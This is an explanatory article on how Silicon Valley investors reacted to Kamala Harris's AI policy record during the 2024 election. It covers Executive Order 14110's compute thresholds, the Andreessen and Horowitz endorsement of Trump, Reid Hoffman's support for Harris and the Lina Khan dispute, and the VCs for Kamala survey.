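# Silicon Valley reactions to Kamala Harris's AI record during the 2024 election

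## What was Harris's AI record when she became the nominee?

Kamala Harris was Joe Biden's vice president from 2021 to 2025 and the Democratic candidate for president in 2024. Silicon Valley investors and executives split publicly over her candidacy. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed Donald Trump and cited the Biden-Harris administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) as one reason. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman backed Harris, as did more than 800 venture capitalists who signed a pledge called VCs for Kamala. Much of the argument about AI concerned Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

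Biden, not Harris, signed the executive order on AI. Her own public record on AI runs from May 2023 to March 2024. It consists mainly of a meeting with company chiefs, promises that those companies and others then made, a speech in London and a policy on the government's use of AI.

### The company chiefs and their promises

On 4 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Biden dropped by. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives agreed only that more safeguards were necessary and that they would keep talking.

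Harris took a firmer position in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023). She wrote that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she and Biden would advance possible new regulations and support new legislation. In July she held a second meeting, with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. According to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), she rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, a phrase she continued to use.

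On 21 July 2023, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Inflection, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test the security of their models, share information about risks and develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies signed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Apple joined on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The commitments were not legally binding, and Michigan Public (2023), carrying an NPR report, noted that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to them. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" the government had, but conceded in the same interview that "we do need legislation."

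### What the order required

Harris had a hand in the order's timing. White House officials told Politico that she had asked in June 2023 for a schedule and had pushed to have a finished order to show abroad. (An advocacy group that admired her work reprinted the article during the campaign, as the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024).)

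*Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long in the Federal Register, and most of it instructs federal agencies on hiring, visas for AI specialists, technical standards, and their own use of AI. Section 4.2 contains the duties on AI developers, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

Section 4.2 applied to "dual-use foundation models." To count as one, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

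- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learned from raw data without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It was useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed well, or with easy changes could perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

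The order's three examples of such tasks were finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, escaping human control through deception, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards built into the product did not exempt a model from the definition.

That last condition is hard to apply to a model that hasn't been built yet. The order instead set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

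| Activity | Reporting line | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations in total | Training plans, security measures, control of the model's weights, safety-test results |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in total | The same |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

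Investors argued about the first of these numbers, the compute threshold for models. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to bring a general model to the model threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so in practice it would take longer. The two units are easy to confuse. An Associated Press article that Fortune ran in July 2024 described the model threshold as a number of calculations per second, which is how the cluster threshold was measured. The model threshold was the total number of calculations used in training.

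A company building a model above the threshold, or intending to, had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. It had to disclose its current and planned training, how it protected that work from intruders, and who owned and held the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to copy it. It also had to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and any steps it had taken to address them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

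The order did not require developers to get a license. Section 4.2 set no passing standard for the tests, banned no models, and gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. A company whose testers found something alarming had to report it but could still sell the model under the order. For models whose weights anyone can download, section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations, but did not restrict their publication.

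The order did point towards further rules. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, including their training and publication. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It also began a process for making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure. An investor could reasonably see the order as a first step towards more regulation. But the duty it imposed was to report, and this fell on the few firms that could afford training on that scale. One of the order's stated principles was to help "small developers and entrepreneurs" against dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data.

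### The London speech

On 1 November 2023, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, the day before she joined British prime minister Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit had drawn criticism for its focus on future catastrophes. According to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity," but argued that other harms could be existential too. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracies facing widespread disinformation. She said AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum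 of AI risk."

Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, replied that people exaggerated the distinction between short-term and long-term risks. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, later told the Associated Press that Harris had "opened the aperture" of the conversation. Others focused more on the first half of the speech than the second. When Harris became the likely nominee, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* cited the speech as evidence that she took threats to human survival seriously.

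Harris's most pointed remarks for investors came later in the speech. She called the voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said more would follow because, without regulation, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers, communities and democracy. She asked Congress for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation." She also overstated the reach of the order Biden had just signed, saying that AI developers would have to submit their safety-test results to the government. The order required this only of developers above the threshold.

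The speech also announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Biden administration placed inside NIST and the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the American Presidency Project's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and give regulators technical guidance. It would leave rulemaking to those regulators. Harris also made smaller announcements: 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, ten foundations had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and the White House budget office was publishing a draft policy on the government's own use of AI.

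That draft became her last major piece of AI work before the campaign. On 28 March 2024, she announced three binding requirements for federal agencies, as recorded in the White House's *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had to verify that their AI tools did not endanger people's rights or safety, publish a yearly list of their AI systems with the risks of each, and appoint a chief AI officer. Her example was a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that a diagnostic tool was not racially biased before doctors used it. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place for a system or stop using it. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) includes an exception that let an agency's leaders keep a system running if they justified why dropping it would increase risks overall or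 badly impede critical work. These were the most detailed rules that Harris announced in person, and they would affect companies only as suppliers to the government.

### How much of it was hers

People who worked with Harris describe her as a leader on AI. FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* cites two unnamed sources with knowledge of the White House who credited her and her office with leading the effort to get the voluntary commitments. One recalled that she "followed up regularly" with the companies. Zients told the New York Times that the commitments were her idea, and Ami Fields-Meyer, a former senior policy adviser to Harris, listed them first among Harris's achievements.

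Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was less impressed. He told FedScoop that Harris's leadership on AI had been "inconsistent," that it was not clear which part of the administration's AI work was hers, and that nobody appeared to have put her in charge of it. He guessed that she ran the meetings with executives because she already knew them.

The order's text supports Mittelsteadt on Harris's formal role. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate the whole effort and made the deputy chief of staff for policy its chair. Harris's chief of staff was one of 28 other named members. Her colleagues' testimony about her informal role deserves some weight, but most of it dates from the summer of 2024, when they had reason to promote her candidacy. Politico reported her push for a finished order in November 2023, before she replaced Biden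 as the candidate, but its sources were officials promoting her trip. Together, the accounts make a good case that she started the voluntary commitments and sped up the order. None of them describes her writing the compute threshold or the reporting rules, the parts that investors disliked most.

The "AI czar" label overstated Harris's formal role. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official with broad authority over one problem, and the label seems to date from coverage of her May 2023 meeting with the four chief executives, which the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The conservative outlet Breitbart ran a headline that she was now the White House's AI czar, and Elon Musk mocked the choice by wishing for "someone who can fix their own WiFi router," as DP Tribune's *Elon Musk mocks vice president's AI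 role* recounts. The mainstream press also used the label. Meyer (2024) wrote in *Kamala Harris said Big Tech was her ‘family’* that Biden had "anointed" her his AI regulation czar, though he had not. In *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*, Chakravorti argued that she had done a czar's work but acknowledged that she never held the title. He also noted that her biography on her campaign website did not mention AI.

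### Older ties, and the dates of the campaign

Harris had known the industry for well over a decade. While running for California attorney general in 2010, she told Google's staff "We're family" and warned against "shortsighted" antitrust enforcement. The investors John Doerr and Ron Conway gave to that campaign, according to Quartz, and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Marc Benioff of Salesforce gave to her re-election. In office she set up a privacy enforcement unit and got Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook to agree to show users an app's privacy policy before they downloaded the app. Ten years later she sought similar negotiated promises from AI companies. By 2019, as a senator running for president, she called Facebook "a utility that has gone unregulated" and was open to breaking it up. Altman donated to that campaign. David E. Harris, who teaches at Berkeley's business school,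 admired Kamala Harris's London speech but did not expect her to take "bold stands" on AI against the big companies.

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024, the same month the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order. Harris was still Biden's running mate, so the two investors were judging Biden's record when they explained their choice. Biden left the race on 21 July, and VCs for Kamala launched on 31 July. In her debate with Trump on 10 September, Harris spoke of winning "the race on AI." According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*, this was the first time a candidate had mentioned the technology in a general-election presidential debate. The vote was on 5 November, 107 days after Biden withdrew.

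## Why did Andreessen and Horowitz cite AI rules in backing Trump?

Andreessen and Horowitz said Biden's executive order on AI would leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies and crush the startups their firm funds. As written, it imposed almost no requirements on startups. They had a stronger case about what later rules might require. AI was only one of their several grievances against Biden.

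### From regulatory capture to China

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech," their name for startups. Their theory was regulatory capture, in which a company grows dominant and then lobbies for rules that it can meet but newcomers can't, until the government is protecting a monopoly or a cartel. They promised to support any politician who supported startups, regardless of party or other views. AI appears in one line of their list of complaints, where they wrote that regulators were being given permission to treat it as they had treated crypto. The essay doesn't mention the order, the compute threshold or Harris.

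They gave the rest of their reasons on 16 July in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a 90-minute podcast they presented as a comparison of the two candidates' technology policies. This time they criticized the order directly. According to Elizabeth Lopatto's article in The Verge, *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz said that startups "will be snuffed out by this kind of regulation," and Andreessen said that the White House was turning the two or three companies it cared about into permanent monopolies. He called the result "an OPEC of AI," after the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

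They also objected to regulating the technology itself instead of its uses. The compute threshold applied regardless of a model's purpose and counted arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so the two investors concluded that the government was regulating mathematics. Horowitz had been making this point since December 2023, when, according to TIME, he criticized efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D." Andreessen said on the podcast that when they raised the objection with White House officials, the officials replied that the government had classified whole fields of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction." Christiaan Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes him as saying that he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

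Finally, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that if regulation slowed American companies, Chinese ones would overtake them. Horowitz cited Europe as a warning, saying it had eliminated almost all innovation by trying to anticipate and prevent harms. He compared writing rules for a future sentient model to banning cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour.

The argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models has some force, because a threshold based on computing power can catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. But the investors also objected to regulators who were policing uses of AI. Lopatto connected the essay's complaint about regulators to a Federal Trade Commission warning against exaggerating what AI products can do, and to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guidance that lenders must give applicants a real reason for refusing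 them credit, even when they use AI. Both concern what companies do with AI rather than how they train models.

The cartel argument also depends on large companies wanting the rules. Some did, and Lopatto notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had lobbied hard for more regulation. But NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the Republicans' promise to scrap the order. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, told TIME that the order created complex burdens for small businesses. It would be odd for NetChoice to oppose the order if its biggest members expected it to shut out their competitors.

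### The platform pledge and the dinner with Trump

The Republicans adopted their platform on 8 July, three days after the essay. They promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation," which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, they would support AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing." Andreessen read the pledge aloud on the podcast, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan.

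Andreessen and Horowitz had already discussed AI rules with Trump. According to extracts in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Andreessen said that they had spent three hours at dinner with Trump ten days earlier, at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, and had "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this." Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz preferred this to what he called the White House's very complicated model of things.

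Techdirt claims that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. This is possible, because the podcast covers the 13 July attempt on Trump's life and came out on 16 July, so a dinner ten days earlier fell between 3 and 6 July, just before the party adopted the platform. But in the passages Techdirt quotes, the two men say only that Trump confirmed the policy, not that they wrote it. Other opponents of the order had also been lobbying against it since Biden signed it.

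It was unclear whether the repeal pledge would win votes. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published by TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over a race to build extremely powerful AI. TIME also noted that repeal might change little at first, since most leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to voluntarily share safety-test information with governments.

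### What it would cost to reach the threshold

Whether the order threatened startups depends largely on how much a company could spend before it had to report anything. A reasonable assumption for 2024 is that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

- 10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
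- 69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

To finish within 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 chips running continuously. The $140 million covers one successful training run, but not staff, data or failed experiments. A startup that spent $10 million on its run would reach about 7 percent of the threshold. According to Lopatto, Andreessen Horowitz had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure. A single run at the threshold would have used about 6 percent of that money.

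Some young companies could spend that much, including OpenAI, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. A company able to pay for such a run could also pay someone to write the reports, which were all that the order required. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's chief technology adviser, said that no model above the threshold existed yet, so in July 2024 the rule that was supposedly killing startups didn't apply to any finished model.

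The investors' best reply is that the threshold could change, since the order let the Commerce Department replace it with conditions of its own. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the original threshold, would cost $1.4 million, which many startups could afford. Andreessen made this kind of argument about tax, predicting that politicians would "walk the numbers up" once a new tax was in place. Even a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

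The order could also affect startups that never trained a large model. Many build on open models, whose weights a bigger company has published. If reporting duties or fear of future rules persuaded that company to keep its weights private, the startups would lose the models they build on. Horowitz complained that White House officials, convinced that only a few companies could field big models, had apparently "never heard of distillation," in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation does let small companies build models cheaply, as long as they have access to a large one. But the order only commissioned a report on open weights, so here too the investors were objecting to a rule that did not yet exist.

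### Tax, crypto and unreturned calls

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) spent more time on AI than on any other policy in the podcast, judging by the chapter times they published with the video. But their remarks on each subject suggest a different order of importance.

| Subject | Approximate time | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 minutes | Perhaps "the biggest technological boom of all time" (Andreessen) |
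| Crypto | 15 minutes | "Probably the most emotional topic" (Horowitz) |
| Tax on unrealized gains | 13 minutes | "The final straw" (Andreessen) |

The tax was a Treasury proposal to take 25 percent a year of the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. A startup founder can be worth that much on paper and have little cash. Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies to pay the tax, and that firms like his would cease to exist. He called the proposal "the thing that tipped me hard on top of everything else." Horowitz then admitted that it probably wouldn't pass. By Andreessen's own account in July, the AI order alone had not been enough to persuade him to back Trump, though this doesn't prove that he cared more about tax than about AI.

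Andreessen and Horowitz had more money at stake in crypto than in AI. Their firm had raised a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022, twice what it had earmarked for AI, and they accused Biden's Securities and Exchange Commission of going outside the law to crush the crypto industry. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reports that the biggest recipient of the pair's donations was Fairshake, a nonpartisan political fund that backs or opposes candidates according to their position on crypto. Their firm had given it $44 million. Andreessen himself gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

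Andreessen's quarrel with the Democrats also began long before the AI order. In an interview with the Hoover Institution after the election, he dated the break to 2013, when employees at social media companies he had invested in turned to activism and the companies began arguing over how to define hate speech and misinformation. He still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 but had serious doubts by 2018 or 2019, and he called the four years after 2020 "completely insane."

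Techdirt's less flattering explanation is that the two men wanted access. On the podcast they listed the officials who had met them, including the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, and those who hadn't. They had tried and failed to see Biden, and Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, later said that Silicon Valley was upset with Biden because he "didn't return their calls." Techdirt adds that the pair made no public complaint when the Trump administration restricted the release of powerful models in 2026. Their silence seems inconsistent with calling such controls intolerable in 2024, but it can't establish what they were thinking then, and Calacanis was describing his peers in general.

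The two men also had ties to Big Tech. Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Lopatto accused him of holding incompatible positions because he complained about the power of large companies and also about regulators who stopped them from buying startups. The two complaints can be consistent, since investors fund startups partly in the hope that a large company will buy them. But they fit together best from the point of view of a venture capital firm, whose interests are narrower than those of "Little Tech." By election day the firm had issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft. In *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed it as a way of finding common ground.

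Even without Biden's executive order on AI, Andreessen and Horowitz would probably not have endorsed him. They also objected to his proposed tax on unrealized capital gains and his administration's crypto policy, and they had been irritated with the Democrats for a decade. Citing AI rules made their case sound more urgent and let them talk about America's future as well as their firm's.

These complaints were aimed at Biden, who withdrew five days after the podcast came out. Lopatto observed that by backing Trump so early, the pair had given up any leverage they might have had with Harris. She had attended one of the barbecues that Horowitz and his wife held at their home in Atherton, according to Arc, and in October Fortune reported that Horowitz would donate to her campaign.

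### Did officials say they would ban AI startups?

On Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024, after the election, Andreessen told a more alarming story about the White House than he and Horowitz had in July. In July, they had said officials believed that only a few companies would be able to build large models and that startups wouldn't matter. Andreessen had also reported the remark about classifying mathematics. Now he described a ban. He said officials had told him and his colleagues in meetings that spring "don't even start startups," because the government was not going to permit them to succeed, and that two or three companies would build AI under the government's complete control. When Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump," according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

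In December 2024, Andreessen told Bari Weiss, host of The Free Press's podcast, that officials planned to put chosen AI companies in a "government cocoon," protect them from competition and control what they did.

If an official said that training was becoming too expensive for all but a few companies, Andreessen, as a startup investor, could easily have mistaken that prediction for a plan to forbid startups. Hetzner, Lopatto and Techdirt also don't mention the ban in their accounts of the July podcast, which Andreessen and Horowitz made to explain their endorsement. Andreessen may have been more discreet while Biden was still running, but he did repeat the remark about mathematics in July, and said he was quoting it verbatim. By November he was also citing the AI meetings, rather than the tax, as what led him to back Trump.

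Weiss asked Sam Altman about the claim later that month. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he replied, in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that there was "never anything like that," and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to run such a scheme. He can speak only for the meetings he attended, and he had a reason to deny the claim, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the protected companies. But he also called the administration "not that effective" in the same interview, which suggests he wasn't trying to protect Biden's officials.

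Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, described a much less settled policy when Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed him in 2025. Klein brought up Andreessen's criticism and summed up Buchanan's position as having done very little to hold the technology back. Buchanan said that the administration had been laying a foundation for systems that would arrive after it left office, and that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. The US AI Safety Institute was part of that foundation, and the next team would have to decide how to regulate. Buchanan was defending his own work, but his account is hard to reconcile with what Andreessen told Rogan, that officials thought the matter was "already over."

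The only source for the alleged ban is therefore Andreessen, who doesn't name the officials who mentioned it in the interviews as quoted. Horowitz backed up the milder July version, but he is Andreessen's business partner and was making the same case on the same podcast. The order's stated aim of helping small developers is evidence against a ban, although officials can say things in private that they would never put in an order. A heated exchange about secrecy and the future of startups probably did take place, but nobody has corroborated the claim that the administration had decided to forbid AI startups.

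David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, revived the story on 1 March 2026. He replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview and added that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to work for Anthropic. The post contained no new evidence about the meetings, but MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, reported that it drew nearly 60 million views. Two days before the post, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over its military use.

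### What Trump's other technology backers said about Harris

By mid-July 2024, Elon Musk, Sacks and Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia Capital also supported Trump, and Sacks had hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised $12 million. Like Andreessen and Horowitz, they had chosen Trump while Biden was still his opponent.

The best-known remarks on the subject by Musk, Sacks and Andreessen contain little about Harris's own decisions. Musk's joke about the WiFi router dates from the "AI czar" coverage of 2023 and was about her competence, not any rule or policy. Sacks criticized Biden's staff in 2026, and Andreessen blamed "the Biden administration" even in interviews after Harris lost. None of these remarks came between 21 July and election day, so they don't show whether Musk, Sacks or Maguire singled out her AI record while she was the candidate. They also don't mention the voluntary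 commitments, the London speech or the rules for federal agencies, which were the parts of the administration's AI policy most closely tied to her.

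## Why did other investors back Harris, and how much did AI matter?

In interviews, some investors who backed Harris stressed the need for a stable country or their opposition to Trump. In a survey of people who had signed the VCs for Kamala pledge, almost half cited agreement with her policies. AI rarely came up. The few who had spoken about Biden's AI order mostly approved of it, and the changes they wanted from Harris were on antitrust, tax and immigration.

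### Hoffman's reasons

Reid Hoffman endorsed Harris on 21 July 2024, the day Biden left the race, saying he supported her "wholeheartedly," according to Fox Business' *LinkedIn co-founder and Democrat megadonor Reid Hoffman endorses VP Harris for president*. Egan reported in *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris* that Hoffman had already given $7 million to Future Forward, the leading super PAC behind Biden and then Harris. (A super PAC can raise unlimited sums to influence an election but can't give them to a candidate.) By early August, Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, put the total at $10 million.

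Hoffman's case for Harris was mainly about the rule of law. In *The business impacts of Trump vs. Harris*, a Masters of Scale interview from the week after Biden withdrew, he said businesses need a stable society before they can invest or hire. He described the election as a choice between a prosecutor and a felon who had tried to overturn the previous result. He told CNN that stability mattered far more than two or three points of corporate tax, and that Trump's tariffs made Harris the more pro-business candidate. In the Masters of Scale interview, he also criticized the Biden administration's handling of crypto and praised Trump's first-term policy of removing an old regulation for each new one.

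The interviewer, Bob Safian, asked whether Hoffman had discussed AI with Harris. Hoffman hadn't, at least not in any depth. He knew of her remarks in London and summarized them as welcoming AI tutors and medical assistants, with guardrails against racial bias and against entrenching the powerful, but he left out her call for legislation. He thought she was interested in the subject "to some degree." In his New York Times essay, *Kamala Harris Can Be the Pro-Innovation President Silicon Valley Needs*, Hoffman quoted her "false choice" line and pointed to stock prices, low unemployment and new factories.

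Hoffman had been much more specific about the order in 2023. Two weeks after Biden signed it, Hoffman called himself "a 95%-98% supporter," according to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*. He endorsed its reporting duties and red-team tests, and the possibility that the government might eventually enforce the voluntary commitments. In December he told Fortune (2023) that the order was a "very good start." In Masters of Scale's *Inside Reid Hoffman’s meeting with President Biden*, he called the process a "masterclass" because officials had obtained promises from companies, then asked outsiders what was missing, and then written the order. Inflection AI, which Hoffman co-founded, was one of the first seven companies to make those promises. Harris's colleagues later credited her with the voluntary commitments, but Hoffman credited Biden and his staff.

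A stake in a leading AI company doesn't explain why one investor welcomed the order and another called it a threat. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, had put some of the first money into OpenAI through his foundation, and supported rules that Andreessen and Horowitz expected to shut out startups, so they could reasonably see him as the kind of insider they had warned about. But their firm had also invested in OpenAI, and Inflection was a startup less than two years old.

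When Hoffman explained why other investors had chosen Trump, he usually started with crypto. He mentioned it in the July interview, and in October VentureBeat reported that he blamed "single issue voters around cryptocurrency" for part of the industry's shift to the right. After the election he told Joe Lonsdale, an investor who had backed Trump, that attacks on crypto and Big Tech had particularly hurt the Democrats, according to Fortune (2025).

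### The dispute over Lina Khan

Section 5.3 of the order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, to consider using its powers to keep the AI market competitive. In November 2023, Hoffman praised the rest of the order but objected to giving the agency this role, saying that nothing was impeding startups.

Days after endorsing Harris, he told CNN that he hoped she would replace FTC chair Lina Khan, whom he called "a person who is not helping America." He said he accepted antitrust enforcement but objected to "waging war" on companies.

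Khan's FTC was investigating a deal between two of Hoffman's companies, Microsoft and Inflection. In March 2024, Microsoft had hired Inflection's other co-founders and much of its staff to run Microsoft's Copilot AI products, and had reportedly paid Inflection $650 million. Inflection remained a separate company, and Microsoft described the arrangement as hiring. According to Fung's *As AI booms, Microsoft’s deal with a startup comes under federal investigation*, the FTC wanted to know whether the deal was really an acquisition that Microsoft should have disclosed to the government. Microsoft said it was confident that it had met its reporting obligations. If such a deal didn't count as an acquisition, a large company could absorb an AI startup's team without a merger review.

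Senator Bernie Sanders accused Hoffman of "arrogance," and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Khan should continue her work. The Service Employees International Union accused Hoffman of donating millions and then demanding that Harris fire an official who fought for workers. According to Michigan Public's *Tech luminaries and VCs go all-in on Kamala Harris campaign* (2024), a coalition that included the labor federation AFL-CIO and the NAACP, a civil rights group, asked Harris to "make clear" that she stood with Khan. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had also said in February that Khan was doing a good job.

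Hoffman said in his defense that he kept his roles as donor and expert separate. Gizmodo's *Is LinkedIn Billionaire Reid Hoffman Trying to Bribe Kamala Harris?* mocked this as a theory that there were several Reid Hoffmans, and CNN's Jake Tapper told him, "You're all the same guy." In early August Hoffman wrote on X that he had never spoken to Harris about Khan, would never presume to demand her removal, and supported Harris whatever she decided. He still thought Khan's attempts to break up companies were bad for innovation. Dayen then revealed that Hoffman and two senior members of Harris's staff were due to join a video call with business leaders. A campaign spokesperson replied that it wasn't an official campaign event.

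Harris took no side in the first weeks of the dispute. An aide told CNN that there had been "no policy discussions" about replacing Khan and that Harris had been the presumptive nominee for three days. Drop Site News' *Kamala Faces Her First Political Test* describes her silence as a strategic decision not to defend Khan, although several of Harris's defenders told the outlet that it was too early to infer anything. Her private view may have been closer to Hoffman's. *First Trump, now Harris* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) relays a New York Times report, based on one unnamed donor, that Harris had criticized Khan's broad view of antitrust powers. A source close to Hoffman told the same reporter that his support "doesn't hinge on anything." None of this is evidence of a bargain, but Hoffman's donations and his seat on Microsoft's board made it hard to see his advice as disinterested.

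In October, the investor Mark Cuban, one of Harris's most active supporters in business, said that he wouldn't keep Khan. Common Dreams quotes him warning that trying to break up the biggest technology companies would "risk our ability to be the best in artificial intelligence." He added on social media, according to Quartz, "This is about AI." He later said that he supported most of what Khan had done and objected mainly to break-ups, according to Raw Story's *Mark Cuban, a top Harris surrogate, clarifies position on antitrust official*.

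Like Andreessen and Horowitz, Cuban feared losing a global race in AI, but he thought America needed its largest companies intact, while they worried about startups. The AI policy that troubled Cuban and Hoffman was antitrust enforcement, which Khan's FTC could pursue under existing law whether or not a future president kept the order.

### What the VCs for Kamala survey found

Leslie Feinzaig, who runs the venture firm Graham & Walker, started VCs for Kamala because she was frustrated that "the loudest voices" seemed to be speaking for the whole industry, according to Parvini and O'Brien (2024). She argued that startups struggle to grow when institutions are unpredictable. More than 4,000 investors and founders joined a video call for the group in August. Roy Bahat of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta used slides to tell them that Harris was normal, would make the country stable and would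 help startups thrive, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs embrace Kamala Harris's vision for an economy that works for all*.

By 28 August, 830 venture capitalists had signed the pledge. That day the group published a survey designed by Kieran Snyder, a former chief executive of the software company Textio, with guidance from Bahat and no input from the campaign. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024), 225 signatories replied anonymously. Of these, 62 percent were men and 66 percent were white. Among those who volunteered a party affiliation, 70 percent were Democrats and the rest were Republicans or independents.

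Snyder (2024), in *The VCs for Kamala Survey*, reports these levels of agreement, among others:

| View | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A handful of billionaires cannot accurately represent the technology industry | 98% |
| Officials cannot regulate technologies like AI and crypto effectively without knowing more about them | 97% |
| Repealing *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, was a mistake | 97% |
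| The US should offer visas to qualified startup founders | 95% |
| More H-1B visas, for skilled foreign workers, would benefit business | 94% |
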